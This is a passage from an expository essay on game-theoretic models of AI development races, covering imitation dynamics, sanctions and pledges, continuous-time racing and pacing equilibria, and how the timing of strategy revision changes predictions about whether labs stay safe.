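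If the lab could instead match its rival within the first round, or if such a narrow finish counted as a tie, the two labs would share the prize and the risk, and each would earn s(1 − p_r) in the units of the small table. Conditionally Safe would then be risk-dominant if 1 + s(1 − p_r) exceeded 2s(1 − p_r), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s. The two thresholds would be the same, and there would be no dilemma zone. The need for regulation in the short race therefore depends on both a one-round reaction lag and a prize that can't be shared.

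In a long race, the half step gives almost no advantage, because the prize adds little per round, and a bad first round makes no visible difference to the average. After the first round, a Conditionally Safe lab earns as much as an unsafe rival, and when two safe labs meet, both stay safe. With the usual numbers and no exposure, the thresholds are as follows.

| | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
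| Safe industry earns more | above 0.33 | above 0.50 |
| Imitation favors Always Safe over Always Unsafe | above 0.78 | above 0.64 |
| Imitation favors Conditionally Safe over Always Unsafe | above 0.78 | above 0.25 |

In the simulations, when the risk is 60%, unsafe labs dominate the short race and the two safe strategies take over in the long one. When the risk is between 25% and 50%, conditional safety wins even though the labs would earn more if all of them were unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore argue that some long races call for encouraging risk-taking.

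This result arises partly because the payoff of a Conditionally Safe lab that meets an unsafe one includes no risk of disaster, even though the lab cuts corners in every round but the first. If the lab ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold in the long race would rise from 0.25 to 0.50, exactly where safe conduct begins to give the industry a higher payoff. The excess caution would then disappear, at least when nobody exposes unsafe labs.

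Frequent exposure can still make labs more careful than their joint earnings justify. If the probability of exposure (p_fo) is 60%, Always Safe is risk-dominant at any level of disaster risk, even though labs would earn more if they were all unsafe when that risk is below about 22%. Exposure works in the long race because it takes away the revenue labs are competing for.

*AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, a popular article by the modelers in The Conversation, calls the two cases sprints and marathons and says that regulating sprints is more urgent. This summarizes the simulations reasonably well, though by the model's own standard a sprint in the innovation or compliance zone needs no regulation.

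### Where time enters

Timing affects these results in several places, starting with how labs compare payoffs. They use the average per round, so reaching the same prize in fewer rounds counts as a gain. If they compared total payoffs for the race instead, two safe labs would get B/2 each and two unsafe labs would expect (1 − p_r)B/2 each, ignoring ordinary revenue. However fast unsafe labs were, safe conduct would then earn the industry more at any risk above zero, eliminating the innovation zone, and imitation would favor safe conduct at risks above 0.67.

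An average per round makes sense if a lab that finishes early can start on the next race, but less sense for a single race to AGI, after which there may be no comparable prize. Finishing early would still have some value, since people would enjoy the benefits sooner, but developing AGI 50% faster would not necessarily make it 50% more valuable.

Labs also change strategies only between races. An Always Unsafe lab that sees a near-disaster in round 40 will keep acting unsafely until the race ends.

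In these imitation models, labs change strategy one at a time. A lab compares itself with one other lab while the rest keep their strategies, so half the industry cannot reconsider at once after the same accident. Nor can several labs change together by signing an agreement on the same day.

Finally, the stationary distribution describes a very long run, whose length depends on the fixation probabilities. The next table gives these probabilities, calculated with the paper's formula, for a short race with 100 labs, two strategies, β = 0.1 and no exposure. "Practically never" means less than once in 10^40 attempts.

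| Disaster risk | Unsafe newcomer converts a safe industry | Safe newcomer converts an unsafe industry | Long-run prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% of attempts | practically never | unsafe |
| 70% | 1 in 1,100 | practically never | unsafe |
| 90% | practically never | 1 in 6,600 | safe |

The first two rows both lie in the dilemma zone. At a risk of 60%, a safe industry would probably collapse after one or two labs tried cutting corners. At 70%, though, it would survive about 1,100 such attempts on average, which would take more than 90 years if one lab tried each month.

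The same thing happens in reverse at 90%. Safe development has a far higher payoff and the model predicts it, but an industry that starts out unsafe would need about 6,600 experiments with Always Safe to switch, or 550 years at one a month. A single safe lab keeps losing to the unsafe majority, and safety becomes an advantage only once about 18 of the 100 labs have adopted it. Conditionally Safe succeeds more often, about 1 time in 900, because it loses less against unsafe rivals. It can therefore speed up the change, though it doesn't move the threshold.

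An industry that starts out mixed would settle on the risk-dominant strategy much sooner. Han describes simulations in which 100 teams begin with strategies chosen at random, and risk dominance compares two strategies in an even mix. The threshold of 0.78 is therefore a good guide to which strategy a mixed industry will adopt, but it gives little indication of how soon an industry with settled habits will change them. An industry with only a few labs, or with labs that revise their strategies very quickly, may behave differently from both.

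### Why treat labs as imitators?

Even labs that employ economists and strategists may copy their rivals, because they may not know enough to calculate their best strategy. That calculation requires an estimate of p_r, and Han points out that data on a technology's risks are scarce early in its development. Han and colleagues connect this with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and can't easily control it afterwards. A lab in that position may reasonably treat a rival's success as evidence about what works.

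Labs may also imitate each other because they fear missing out. In the journal version of their paper, Han and colleagues note that believing that a race exists can start one, whether or not the belief was true at first. A model of imitation can represent this more easily than a model in which every lab knows the payoffs.

A population of 100 labs seems odd when only a few companies build the most advanced models. The modelers reply, in The Conversation, that there are hundreds of AI races, some over marketing tools and others over military systems. On this view, a lab can see which strategies succeeded in other races before it enters its own. Imitation between races is therefore more plausible for AI products in general than for AGI, because no AGI race has finished yet.

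Experiments with people partly support the imitation view. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) write that the copying rule can represent many of the ways people revise their choices in the laboratory. A simplified evolutionary model also reproduced the pattern of choices that Fernández Domingos and Han observed in their experimental race. But *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites evidence that imitation alone can't explain up to 38% of strategy changes. It adds that people don't simply copy others when their interests conflict, as those of competing labs plainly do.

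The imitation rule compares expected payoffs, which already include the risk of disaster, whereas a real lab sees what happened to its rivals. If cutting corners leads to disaster 10% of the time, nine out of ten reckless labs will look successful. Labs that copied what they saw would underestimate the danger until enough disasters had occurred, and a large enough disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. Imitation is therefore more believable for failures that happen often and do limited damage than for the AGI failures that worry people most.

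### Who competes with whom

In the original model, every lab can meet every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead placed labs on networks, where each lab competes with its neighbors and copies only them. They used two strategies, Always Safe and Always Unsafe. On a regular grid, where each lab has four neighbors, the results barely differed from those of the original model.

The results changed a good deal on scale-free networks, in which most labs have few connections and a few hubs have very many. In short races, unsafe conduct became less common, and the part of the dilemma zone that needed regulation shrank, though it didn't disappear. In long races, these networks made risk-taking more common where it benefited the industry, and sometimes where it didn't.

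The effect depends on hubs earning more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each lab's payoff by its number of connections, the results were nearly the same as on the grid. The finding therefore applies to an industry in which the best-connected companies make more money in total and others copy them for it. It doesn't show that every uneven industry will be safer.

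Cimpeanu and colleagues then forced some labs to stay safe permanently, starting with the best connected. In short races, a small number of these committed labs greatly reduced unsafe conduct. In long races, committing only the best-connected lab, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make the entire population safe, even when everyone would have gained more by taking risks. Committed labs help in this model by remaining successful examples for others to imitate, whereas a lab that can't abandon its safety level in *Racing to the Precipice* helps by changing its rival's calculation.

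The networks model keeps nearly the same timing. Each lab plays its neighbors, and then at most one lab may copy another. Cimpeanu and colleagues also let all labs revise at once and found similar results, which is evidence that the one-at-a-time assumption isn't responsible for them. They set β to 1, in line with laboratory experiments, but this value is hard to carry over from the experiments because β multiplies the difference in payoffs and so depends on their units. When payoffs differ by 50, as they easily can in the short race, β = 1 makes copying the lab with the higher payoff practically certain.

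### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Labs can also try to influence one another during a race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a strategy in which a lab acts safely and slows down a rival after the rival acts unsafely in a round, for example by reporting the rival or refusing to share knowledge with it. The lab gives up some of its own speed to do this.

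Even inefficient sanctions can help. If each sanction slows both labs by 0.75, an unsafe lab with s = 1.5 drops to half its speed and the safe lab is left with only 0.25. The sanctioning strategy then beats Always Unsafe when the risk is above about 0.67, down from 0.78 before. If the sanction stops both labs completely, this threshold falls to 0.33, and sanctioning beats Always Unsafe across the whole dilemma zone. Unsafe development earns nothing in that case because neither lab ever reaches the prize.

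Sanctions that slow the rival much more than the lab imposing them cause a different problem. If a sanction cuts the safe lab's speed by 0.3 to 0.7 and its rival's by 1 to 0.5, the safe lab wins the race. The sanctioning strategy can then spread even in the innovation zone, where the labs would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

Rewards avoid this problem. In the same paper, labs using another safe strategy help safe rivals move faster but slow themselves down. If the help adds y to the rival's speed and takes x from the giver's, the strategy is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe when p_r is above 1 − (1 + y − x)/(3s). With y = 3, x = 1.5 and s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.44. Labs that give rewards never become common, because Always Safe labs accept the help without returning it. They can still start a shift away from unsafe conduct, after which Always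 Safe takes over and eventually gives way to Always Unsafe again. In most of the dilemma zone, sanctions reduce unsafe conduct at least as well as rewards do. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to sanction unsafe labs without knowing the level of risk. In their model, two labs may agree to be safe before a race, if both accept. A lab that breaks the agreement can then be slowed down, while one that never agreed can take risks without punishment.

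In four of the model's five strategies, labs are either safe or unsafe and either join agreements or stay out. Labs using the fifth join, keep their word and punish rivals that don't. Unsafe labs that stay out dominate at low risk, labs that punish dominate at intermediate risk, and safe labs that stay out dominate at high risk. At each level of risk, the industry moves toward the conduct that benefits it most. When punishment is weak, some labs promise safety and then break their word. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing instead of rival labs.

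Gan's skepticism about voluntary pledges on speed can be reconciled with this finding, because the labs in his model have no way to punish a broken promise, whereas the labs here slow down an offender in the next round. Refusing to make a promise also puts a lab at a disadvantage here, because the punishing labs play unsafe against any rival that hasn't agreed to be safe.

The sanctions and pledges change what labs can do during a race, but not when they revise their strategies. Labs still judge complete races, copy one at a time and rarely explore, and the results still describe behavior over the very long run. The sanctions also take effect after one round out of about a hundred, and a safe lab always notices when its rival cuts corners. If a lab were caught only after it had finished, it would already have the prize.

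## The view that labs watch each other and respond at once

In a third group of models, each lab watches its rivals continuously and can respond instantly, so no lab can build a lead before the others react. In the imitation models, by contrast, a safe lab needs a full round to respond to an unsafe rival, and the rival keeps the half step it gains in that round.

If the payoffs in the first table's prisoner's dilemma are monthly earnings in a 24-month race, two safe labs earn 3 a month each. Suppose B turns unsafe after six months, and A responds by turning unsafe for the rest of the race. If A takes a month to respond, B earns 1 more in that month than if both had stayed safe, then 1 less in each of the remaining 17. If A responds at once, B earns 1 less in each of the 18 months left. B has good reason to expect this response, because turning unsafe is A's best response to an unsafe rival.

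*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) begins with a case from the airline industry. In the early 1990s, a computerized system let airlines watch each other's fares and change their own quickly. According to the US Department of Justice, this made it easier for them to cooperate to keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

### A race with no last round

If everyone knows which round is the last, neither lab can punish the other afterwards, so both play unsafe in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they play unsafe then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Shorter rounds don't prevent it, because the reasoning applies to 720 daily rounds just as it does to 24 monthly ones.

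In continuous time, the argument cannot start, because no moment comes immediately before the deadline. Theorists disagree about what happens instead, and Friedman and Oprea describe three predictions. If players have a minimum reaction time, however short, the game is a long series of rounds and nobody cooperates. *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (Simon and Stinchcombe, 1989) predicts cooperation throughout if players discard any strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod found that almost any pattern of behavior can last if it gives each player at least the payoff from mutual defection.

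The prediction that nobody cooperates depends on players chasing very small gains. Suppose A plays safe until the last round, unless B turns unsafe first. With the payoffs above, A's total is never more than 3 points below the best it could have earned, whenever B planned to turn unsafe. That is an eighth of a point per round in a race of 24 rounds, and about 0.004 in a race of 720. If A turns unsafe much too early, it can earn almost a full point less in each remaining round. Roy Radner studied strategies of this kind in 1986. Labs that ignore tiny gains could cooperate nearly to the end, and the gains they have to ignore get smaller as they respond faster.

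Instant response also means that the players' strategies may no longer determine what happens. Kamada and Rao (2023), in *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games*, give an example that carries over easily to labs. Suppose two labs each follow the rule of speeding up at the earliest moment in the sequence one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on. There is always an earlier moment in the sequence, so the labs break this rule whenever they speed up. They also break it if they never do. Other rules allow several different courses of events.

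Simon and Stinchcombe deal with this by treating continuous time as rounds on an infinitely fine grid. They allow only strategies whose results approach the same limit however the grid is refined, and they restrict how often a player can change its action. Bergin and MacLeod require each player to keep its action for some interval, however short. They call this condition inertia, but it has little to do with how slowly organizations change, since an interval of a millisecond would satisfy it.

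### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a pause preserves what it has already built. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

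There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, the firms share a risk of disaster that may grow with its distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up.

Until a disaster, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profits at the rate

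exp(αA₁ − βA₂).

Each firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing.

Here too, a strategy may not determine a single outcome. Suppose a firm races except when its capability exactly equals the threshold, where it slows to speed g. A firm that reaches the threshold could stay there or continue past it, because its speed at a single instant has no effect on its capability. Fudenberg and Koh allow both paths and value a strategy by whichever path is best for the firm. An equilibrium outcome must then be a single path that gives both firms those values.

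To compare racing with pacing, they define the effective hazard h. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual hazard, which may rise as the race goes on. Three values, each per unit of a firm's current profit, then determine the result:

- If both firms race forever, each gets 1/(r − (α − β) + h).
- If both pace along the threshold forever, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)).
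- If one firm paces while a rival far behind it races, the leader gets about 1/(r + β − gα).

Joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same when h = (1 − g)(α − β). Racing and pacing alone are worth the same when h = (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The next table adds r = 3, a value from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Pace alone | Equilibria |
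|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing; permanent pacing is impossible |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing; racing everywhere is impossible |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, the firms discount profits at 30% a year, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for real companies.

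The equilibria in the table are Markov perfect, meaning each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the threshold. Below the lower cutoff, a firm that starts level with its rival can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing. Whatever its rival does, the firm then sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much profit. Since pacing is worth less than the racing payoff, the firm won't pace forever.

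Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. The risk-free time it can spend on the threshold before the rival catches up is worth more than the lead it gives up. The rival's effect on profits, β, doesn't appear in this cutoff because the rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader slows down.

### Why racing and pacing can both last

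Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, yet racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the threshold, 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the speed of safety and the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

Slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader if both firms then pace, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume. Racing from the start is worth 0.345. The first steps of the slowdown are the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects to happen after the follower draws level.

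The follower in the racing equilibrium sees the slowdown immediately and could match it without delay. It doesn't, because its strategy is to race in every situation. Faster reactions wouldn't help, since the firms already react as fast as possible. To stop racing, both would have to change strategies, and neither gains by changing alone.

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, so the firms don't both slow down at once. The leader either waits or keeps racing, depending on how far ahead of safety the firms are. The follower has a reason to hurry because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival.

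Labs that can change speed at any moment may still lose their reason to slow down if they race for too long. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two tied firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.124 units of time, or 15 months if a unit is ten years. Because safety moves at half the firms' top speed, they reach that limit after racing past the threshold for 15 months. Beyond it, under the pacing strategy they race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

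Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out the racing equilibrium. The result is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above safety, because faster safety progress then also makes racing less dangerous. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is close to 1.

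Firms might also base their choices on past actions. In a grim trigger strategy, both firms pace until one stops pacing, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The lower cutoff does not change, because no threat can push a firm below the payoff it can secure by racing.

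If labs respond instantly, a lab that broke a voluntary pledge to limit its speed would immediately face a rival at full speed. Such a pledge, the kind Gan doubted, could then hold without a court or regulator to enforce it, if the danger is great enough and each lab expects the other to keep it.

Cooperation between firms doesn't always make the world safer. When the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, and r plus the hazard is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. The firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted some of society's losses.

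### When a stop is final

The firms in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's July 2026 paper, have fewer options. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and then it can never start again. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so the danger ends when the last firm stops. The firms then keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

When firms observe each other perfectly, there is an upper limit to how far the frontier advances. Suppose a firm is level with its rival and wrongly believes the rival is about to stop. Getting ahead would raise its profits at some rate, but continuing exposes it to the hazard. The limit is the first point at which the hazard is at least as high as that rate, so that even this optimistic firm would stop.

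The proof works backward from the case where one firm is left. If only one firm is still active at the ceiling, its rival has stopped for good, so the remaining firm stops too. If both are active, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and, as the last one left, stop immediately. Either firm can therefore bring about a joint stop, which it prefers to continuing, so neither goes past the ceiling.

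The frontier also has a lower limit, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In this model, a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to continue and may strengthen it, so the last active firm always goes at least that far.

Between the limits, the firms can either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times, in which case the frontier ends up below it. They can't agree to stop together earlier, because each would let the other stop and then carry on alone. A firm that has stopped for good can't punish the other for this.

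In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete in a contest where a firm's technology increases both the size of its prize and its share. When two firms have equal technology, further progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially, reaching 0.8 at time 3.47, the ceiling. The table also shows the probability of disaster that each hazard implies. The examples use different profit functions, so their time units aren't comparable.

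| Example | Floor | Ceiling | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest for a larger share | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% to 78% |
| Same contest, with equal shares whatever the firms do | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% |
| Firms whose production costs fall with better technology | 0.51 | 0.59 | 23% to 25% |

In the contest for a larger share, Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the ceiling, even though each observes the other perfectly. They stop only after running a 78% risk of disaster. If the hazard stayed at 0.2 instead of growing, there would be no ceiling.

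The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a permanent risk remained, firms would compare the gain from continuing with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of r and the hazard's level. In the contest, that ratio never reaches 0.4, so firms gaining at a rate of 0.8 would never stop. A firm that already faces a severe risk has less future profit to protect, so it loses less from a little more danger.

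Finally, the argument requires stops to be permanent. If firms could resume, a firm at the ceiling couldn't count on its rival to stay stopped. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could then sustain a worse outcome, in which the race continues beyond the ceiling, but could also support a better one, in which both firms stop well before it.

### How much depends on the ideal conditions

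*Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers only two firms. The argument for the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and stop in turn. With five labs, however, the first to stop has to rely on four others to follow. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that if several advanced labs create more danger than one, a lab that drops out lowers the hazard for the rest and may encourage them to race longer.

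Both models also assume that the firms know the hazard. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 but one firm believes it is 0.4. With the numbers used earlier, that firm values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races no matter how quickly it can observe and respond to its rival. Better monitoring of competitors won't resolve a disagreement about the hazard.

The firms must also be rational and know that their rivals are. A firm at the ceiling stops because it expects its rival to work out that stopping is now best. In the same paper, Fudenberg and Koh show that doubts about a rival's rationality can lead to racing in every equilibrium.

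Changing speed is free in both models, but a real lab may have to break contracts, reassign staff or leave expensive chips idle. In the earlier example, slowing down was worth 0.370 to the leader if it led to pacing, while racing was worth 0.345. If a unit of time is ten years, the difference equals about three months of the leader's current profit. If slowing down had a one-time cost greater than that, the leader would race instead. But if speeding up again were costly, a lab that had slowed down would be less likely to break away.

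A fast response is useful only if labs respond to what their rivals have actually done. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, studied two firms that try to keep prices high by limiting output. Neither firm sees the other's output, only a market price that depends on their total output and random noise. When new information arrives continuously and the firms can react quickly enough, cooperation becomes impossible.

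A firm that decides more often has less evidence for each decision. Price wars then start by mistake so often that they destroy the gains from cooperation. Waiting longer gives firms better evidence but also gives a cheater more time to profit, so cooperation works best at an intermediate speed. Sannikov and Skrzypacz cite a cartel selling the amino acid lysine that tried and failed to police itself by watching a target price. Its members then had their trade association collect each company's sales every month, which gave them slower information but showed who was cheating.

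This result applies only partly to AI labs because they release models under their own names, so rivals can usually tell who has moved ahead. Evidence can also arrive as a single event instead of a noisy stream. Earlier work by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, which Sannikov and Skrzypacz discuss, found that some cooperation can survive frequent decisions if the events are signs of cheating, but not if they are signs of good behavior. An employee's report that a lab had secretly sped up would be a sign of cheating. Rumors that the industry is moving faster are more like the lysine price, and labs that reacted to every rumor could start an unintended race.

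## Whether strategies change more slowly than the interactions they are judged by

Labs in the imitation models revise their strategies only between races, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models never revise theirs. Either way, a strategy changes much more slowly than the events that show whether it works. A real lab might rewrite its safety policy after one bad launch or after seeing a single rival succeed, and game theorists have found that revising strategies this quickly can reverse a model's prediction.

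### A few games per revision

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006), in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, vary k, the number of games that players complete before anyone revises a strategy. In their simplest setup, two players drawn at random from a population of 100 play a game and keep their payoffs. After k games, a randomly picked player copies the strategy of another player, who is chosen with a probability proportional to their payoff. All payoffs then return to zero, and the cycle starts again.

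When k is large, everyone has played many times and payoffs are close to their long-run averages. When k is 1, only two players have earned anything, so each revision depends on a tiny, very noisy sample, and nobody can copy the other 98 players, however good their strategies are.

A companion paper, *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation*, illustrates the effect with a stag hunt. When two stag hunters meet, they get 6 each, and two hare hunters get 2 each. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 5. If half the population hunts stag, both strategies average 3.5 over many games, so neither has an advantage.

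If a player instead revises after every game, about a quarter of revisions follow a game between two stag hunters, and the reviser copies stag. Another quarter follow a game between two hare hunters, and the reviser copies hare. These cases cancel out. In the remaining half, the hare hunter earns 5 and the stag hunter earns 1, so the hare hunter is five times as likely to be copied. Hare is therefore copied in about two thirds of all revisions, and it almost always takes over the population.

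When k is 1, the payoffs for meeting one's own kind (R and P) have no influence. The strategy that earns more in a mixed pair, where the payoffs are T and S, wins from almost any starting point. In a prisoner's dilemma this strategy would have won anyway, but in other games a different one might have.

The Harmony game is the most extreme case, because it contains no conflict and cooperating is the best response to whatever the other player does. With Roca and colleagues' payoffs, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0.01 each, and in a mixed pair the defector gets 0.75 and the cooperator 0.25. Yet if 90 of 100 players start out cooperating and someone revises after every game, their formula gives cooperation only about a 1.5% chance of taking over. This is because a defector paired with a cooperator earns more than its partner, even though it would earn more still by cooperating.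 At k = 10, cooperation takes over from almost every starting point.

In the Snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Two labs that both need some shared safety research might be in this position, since each would rather do the work than leave it undone, but would prefer that the other do it. With slow revision, Roca and colleagues' population settles at about 19% cooperators and stays there for a very long time. At k = 5, this mixture does not last, and the population drifts toward universal defection.

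Roca and colleagues tested whether these results only reflect how few players take part when k is small. They gave everyone some payoff from outside the game, so that people who hadn't played could still be copied. When the outside payoff was about as large as the payoff from the game, the bias toward hare in a stag hunt shrank but was still easy to see. When it was ten times as large, copying became nearly random. Larger populations didn't remove the effect either.

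This rule would make safety almost impossible to sustain in the short AI race of Han and colleagues. With their usual numbers, a safe lab that meets an unsafe one earns 0.6 per round, while its rival earns an average of about 152 × (1 − p_r), where p_r is the disaster risk. If labs revised after every race, unsafe development would spread at any disaster risk below 99.6%, compared with 78% in the original model.

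That figure relies on expected payoffs. If labs instead copied whichever strategy they saw earn more, safety would gain ground once disasters became more likely than not, because a disaster would leave the unsafe lab with nothing and even a payoff of 0.6 would look better. When labs revise their strategies quickly, outcomes depend on individual encounters, which include visible disasters if the race is dangerous enough.

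Roca and colleagues erase all payoffs after each revision, but a lab that reviews its policy every month can still consider the past five years. So how often a lab revises its strategy doesn't by itself determine k. A lab's k is low if its decisions rest on one or two recent outcomes. That may be true even of a lab that reviews its strategy only once every three years, if it has seen only one race.

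### Two schedules, two winners

Economists had found something similar while studying the stag hunt. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) let players occasionally switch strategies at random. They found that when these switches are rare, a large population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Their players, like those of Han and colleagues, earn the average payoff from meeting everyone else.

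Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, changed the matching so that each player meets only one randomly chosen partner before the population compares how well each strategy did on average. The population now settles on the efficient equilibrium, which gives everyone a higher payoff, and reaches it relatively fast.

The stag hunt from the beginning shows why. In that game, two safe labs get 3 each, a lab that plays safe alone gets 0, and an unsafe lab always gets 2. Suppose there are 100 labs, and after each period all of them adopt whichever strategy had the higher average payoff. The table shows how many labs must switch by chance in the same period to move the whole industry to the other strategy.

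| Matching before each revision | From all safe to all unsafe | From all unsafe to all safe |
|---|---|---|
| Every lab meets every other | 34 labs | 68 labs |
| Every lab meets one other | 26 labs | 2 labs |

If every lab meets every other, two safe labs in an unsafe industry do badly because they mostly meet unsafe rivals. But if each lab has only one encounter, the two safe labs may happen to meet each other. They then earn 3 each while every other lab earns 2, and the whole industry copies them. An equally small accident can't undo the change, because it takes at least 26 unsafe labs to pull down the safe labs' average earnings.

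This seems to contradict Roca and colleagues, who found that a single game per revision favors hare, but the two models use different comparisons. Roca and colleagues reward individual players, so the outcome depends on mixed pairs, where the player who took advantage of the other wins. Robson and Vega-Redondo compare the average results of whole strategies, so if two safe labs happen to be paired, their result can make safety look good to every lab. The assumption that labs revise after every encounter therefore can't support a prediction unless the modeler also says whose results the labs look at.

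The efficient result is also fragile. Miękisz proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails even with random matching if the population is small enough. With the payoffs above, that means fewer than four players, or fewer than seven if an unsafe lab gets 2.5 instead of 2 from meeting a safe one. In the second case, one lab's experiment with being unsafe could start a collapse in a safe industry of six, because that lab would earn 2.5 while its partner's loss would lower the average of the other five to 2.4.

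More encounters between revisions also bring back the result of Kandori and colleagues, because luck averages out. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof study when the remaining luck is small enough to ignore in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*. Even a little luck can matter if random experiments are rarer still. For any fixed number of encounters per revision, making experiments ever rarer eventually favors the efficient equilibrium in a large population. If the number of encounters grows without limit first, the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected instead.

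### Revising together or one at a time

In the last example, two lucky safe labs can convert the industry only because every lab reacts to the same lucky period. If only one lab could switch before the next round of matching, the two safe labs would probably meet unsafe partners in that round and lose their advantage. Miękisz showed that a large population with a fixed rate of experimentation spends most of its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium when players revise one at a time, but at the efficient one when they all revise at once.

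The best-known warning that the order of revisions can change a model's result comes from a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a square lattice who simultaneously copied their best-scoring neighbors, and cooperators survived indefinitely in shifting patterns. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance (1993) repeated the simulation on a lattice of 99 by 99 players, with one defector in the middle. They reproduced the patterns when players revised simultaneously, but when players revised one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

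Huberman and Glance argued that few social systems have a global clock that makes everyone act at the same time. They also had players, still moving one at a time, act on out-of-date scores, and found that longer delays led to more cooperation.

Huberman and Glance's example turned out to be unusual. Roca and colleagues later tested both orders across a wide range of games for their review *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*. The order had almost no effect when players copied a better-paid neighbor with a probability that rose with the difference in payoffs. It mattered mainly when players always copied their best-paid neighbor, and then only in one region of games, which includes theirs. Similarly, the results of Cimpeanu and colleagues' AI race simulations hardly changed when all labs revised their strategies together.

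The order of revision therefore matters less in those models than the number of outcomes each revision is based on. The order could matter more in an industry where labs follow the current leader without hesitation. If they all rewrote their policies within a month of the same accident, they would be reacting to one piece of evidence, without seeing how the first lab's change worked out.

### Five labs instead of a hundred

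The threshold above which imitation favors safety in the short race assumes a large population. Han and colleagues don't calculate what happens with only a few labs, but their formulas allow it. The results below use those formulas with smaller population sizes.

In a population of Z labs that race in pairs, a lab never meets itself. A lone unsafe lab meets only safe rivals, while each safe lab has one unsafe rival among its Z − 1 opponents. With 100 labs this hardly affects the safe labs' average, but with five it affects a quarter of their races. Taking this into account, a safe newcomer is more likely to take over an unsafe industry than the reverse if

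(Z − 2)Π(safe, safe) + ZΠ(safe, unsafe) > ZΠ(unsafe, safe) + (Z − 2)Π(unsafe, unsafe),

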